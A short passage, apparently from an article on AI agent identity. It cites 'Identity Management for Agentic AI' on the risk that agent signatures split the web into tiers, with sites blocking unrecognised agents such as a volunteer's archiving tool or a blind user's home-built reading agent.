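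*Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that signatures could similarly divide the web into two tiers, with sites admitting identified agents and restricting anonymous ones. A large retailer could easily register its agents, but sites might block software they don't recognize, such as the software a volunteer uses to run a small archive or a blind user's home-built agent that reads websites aloud.
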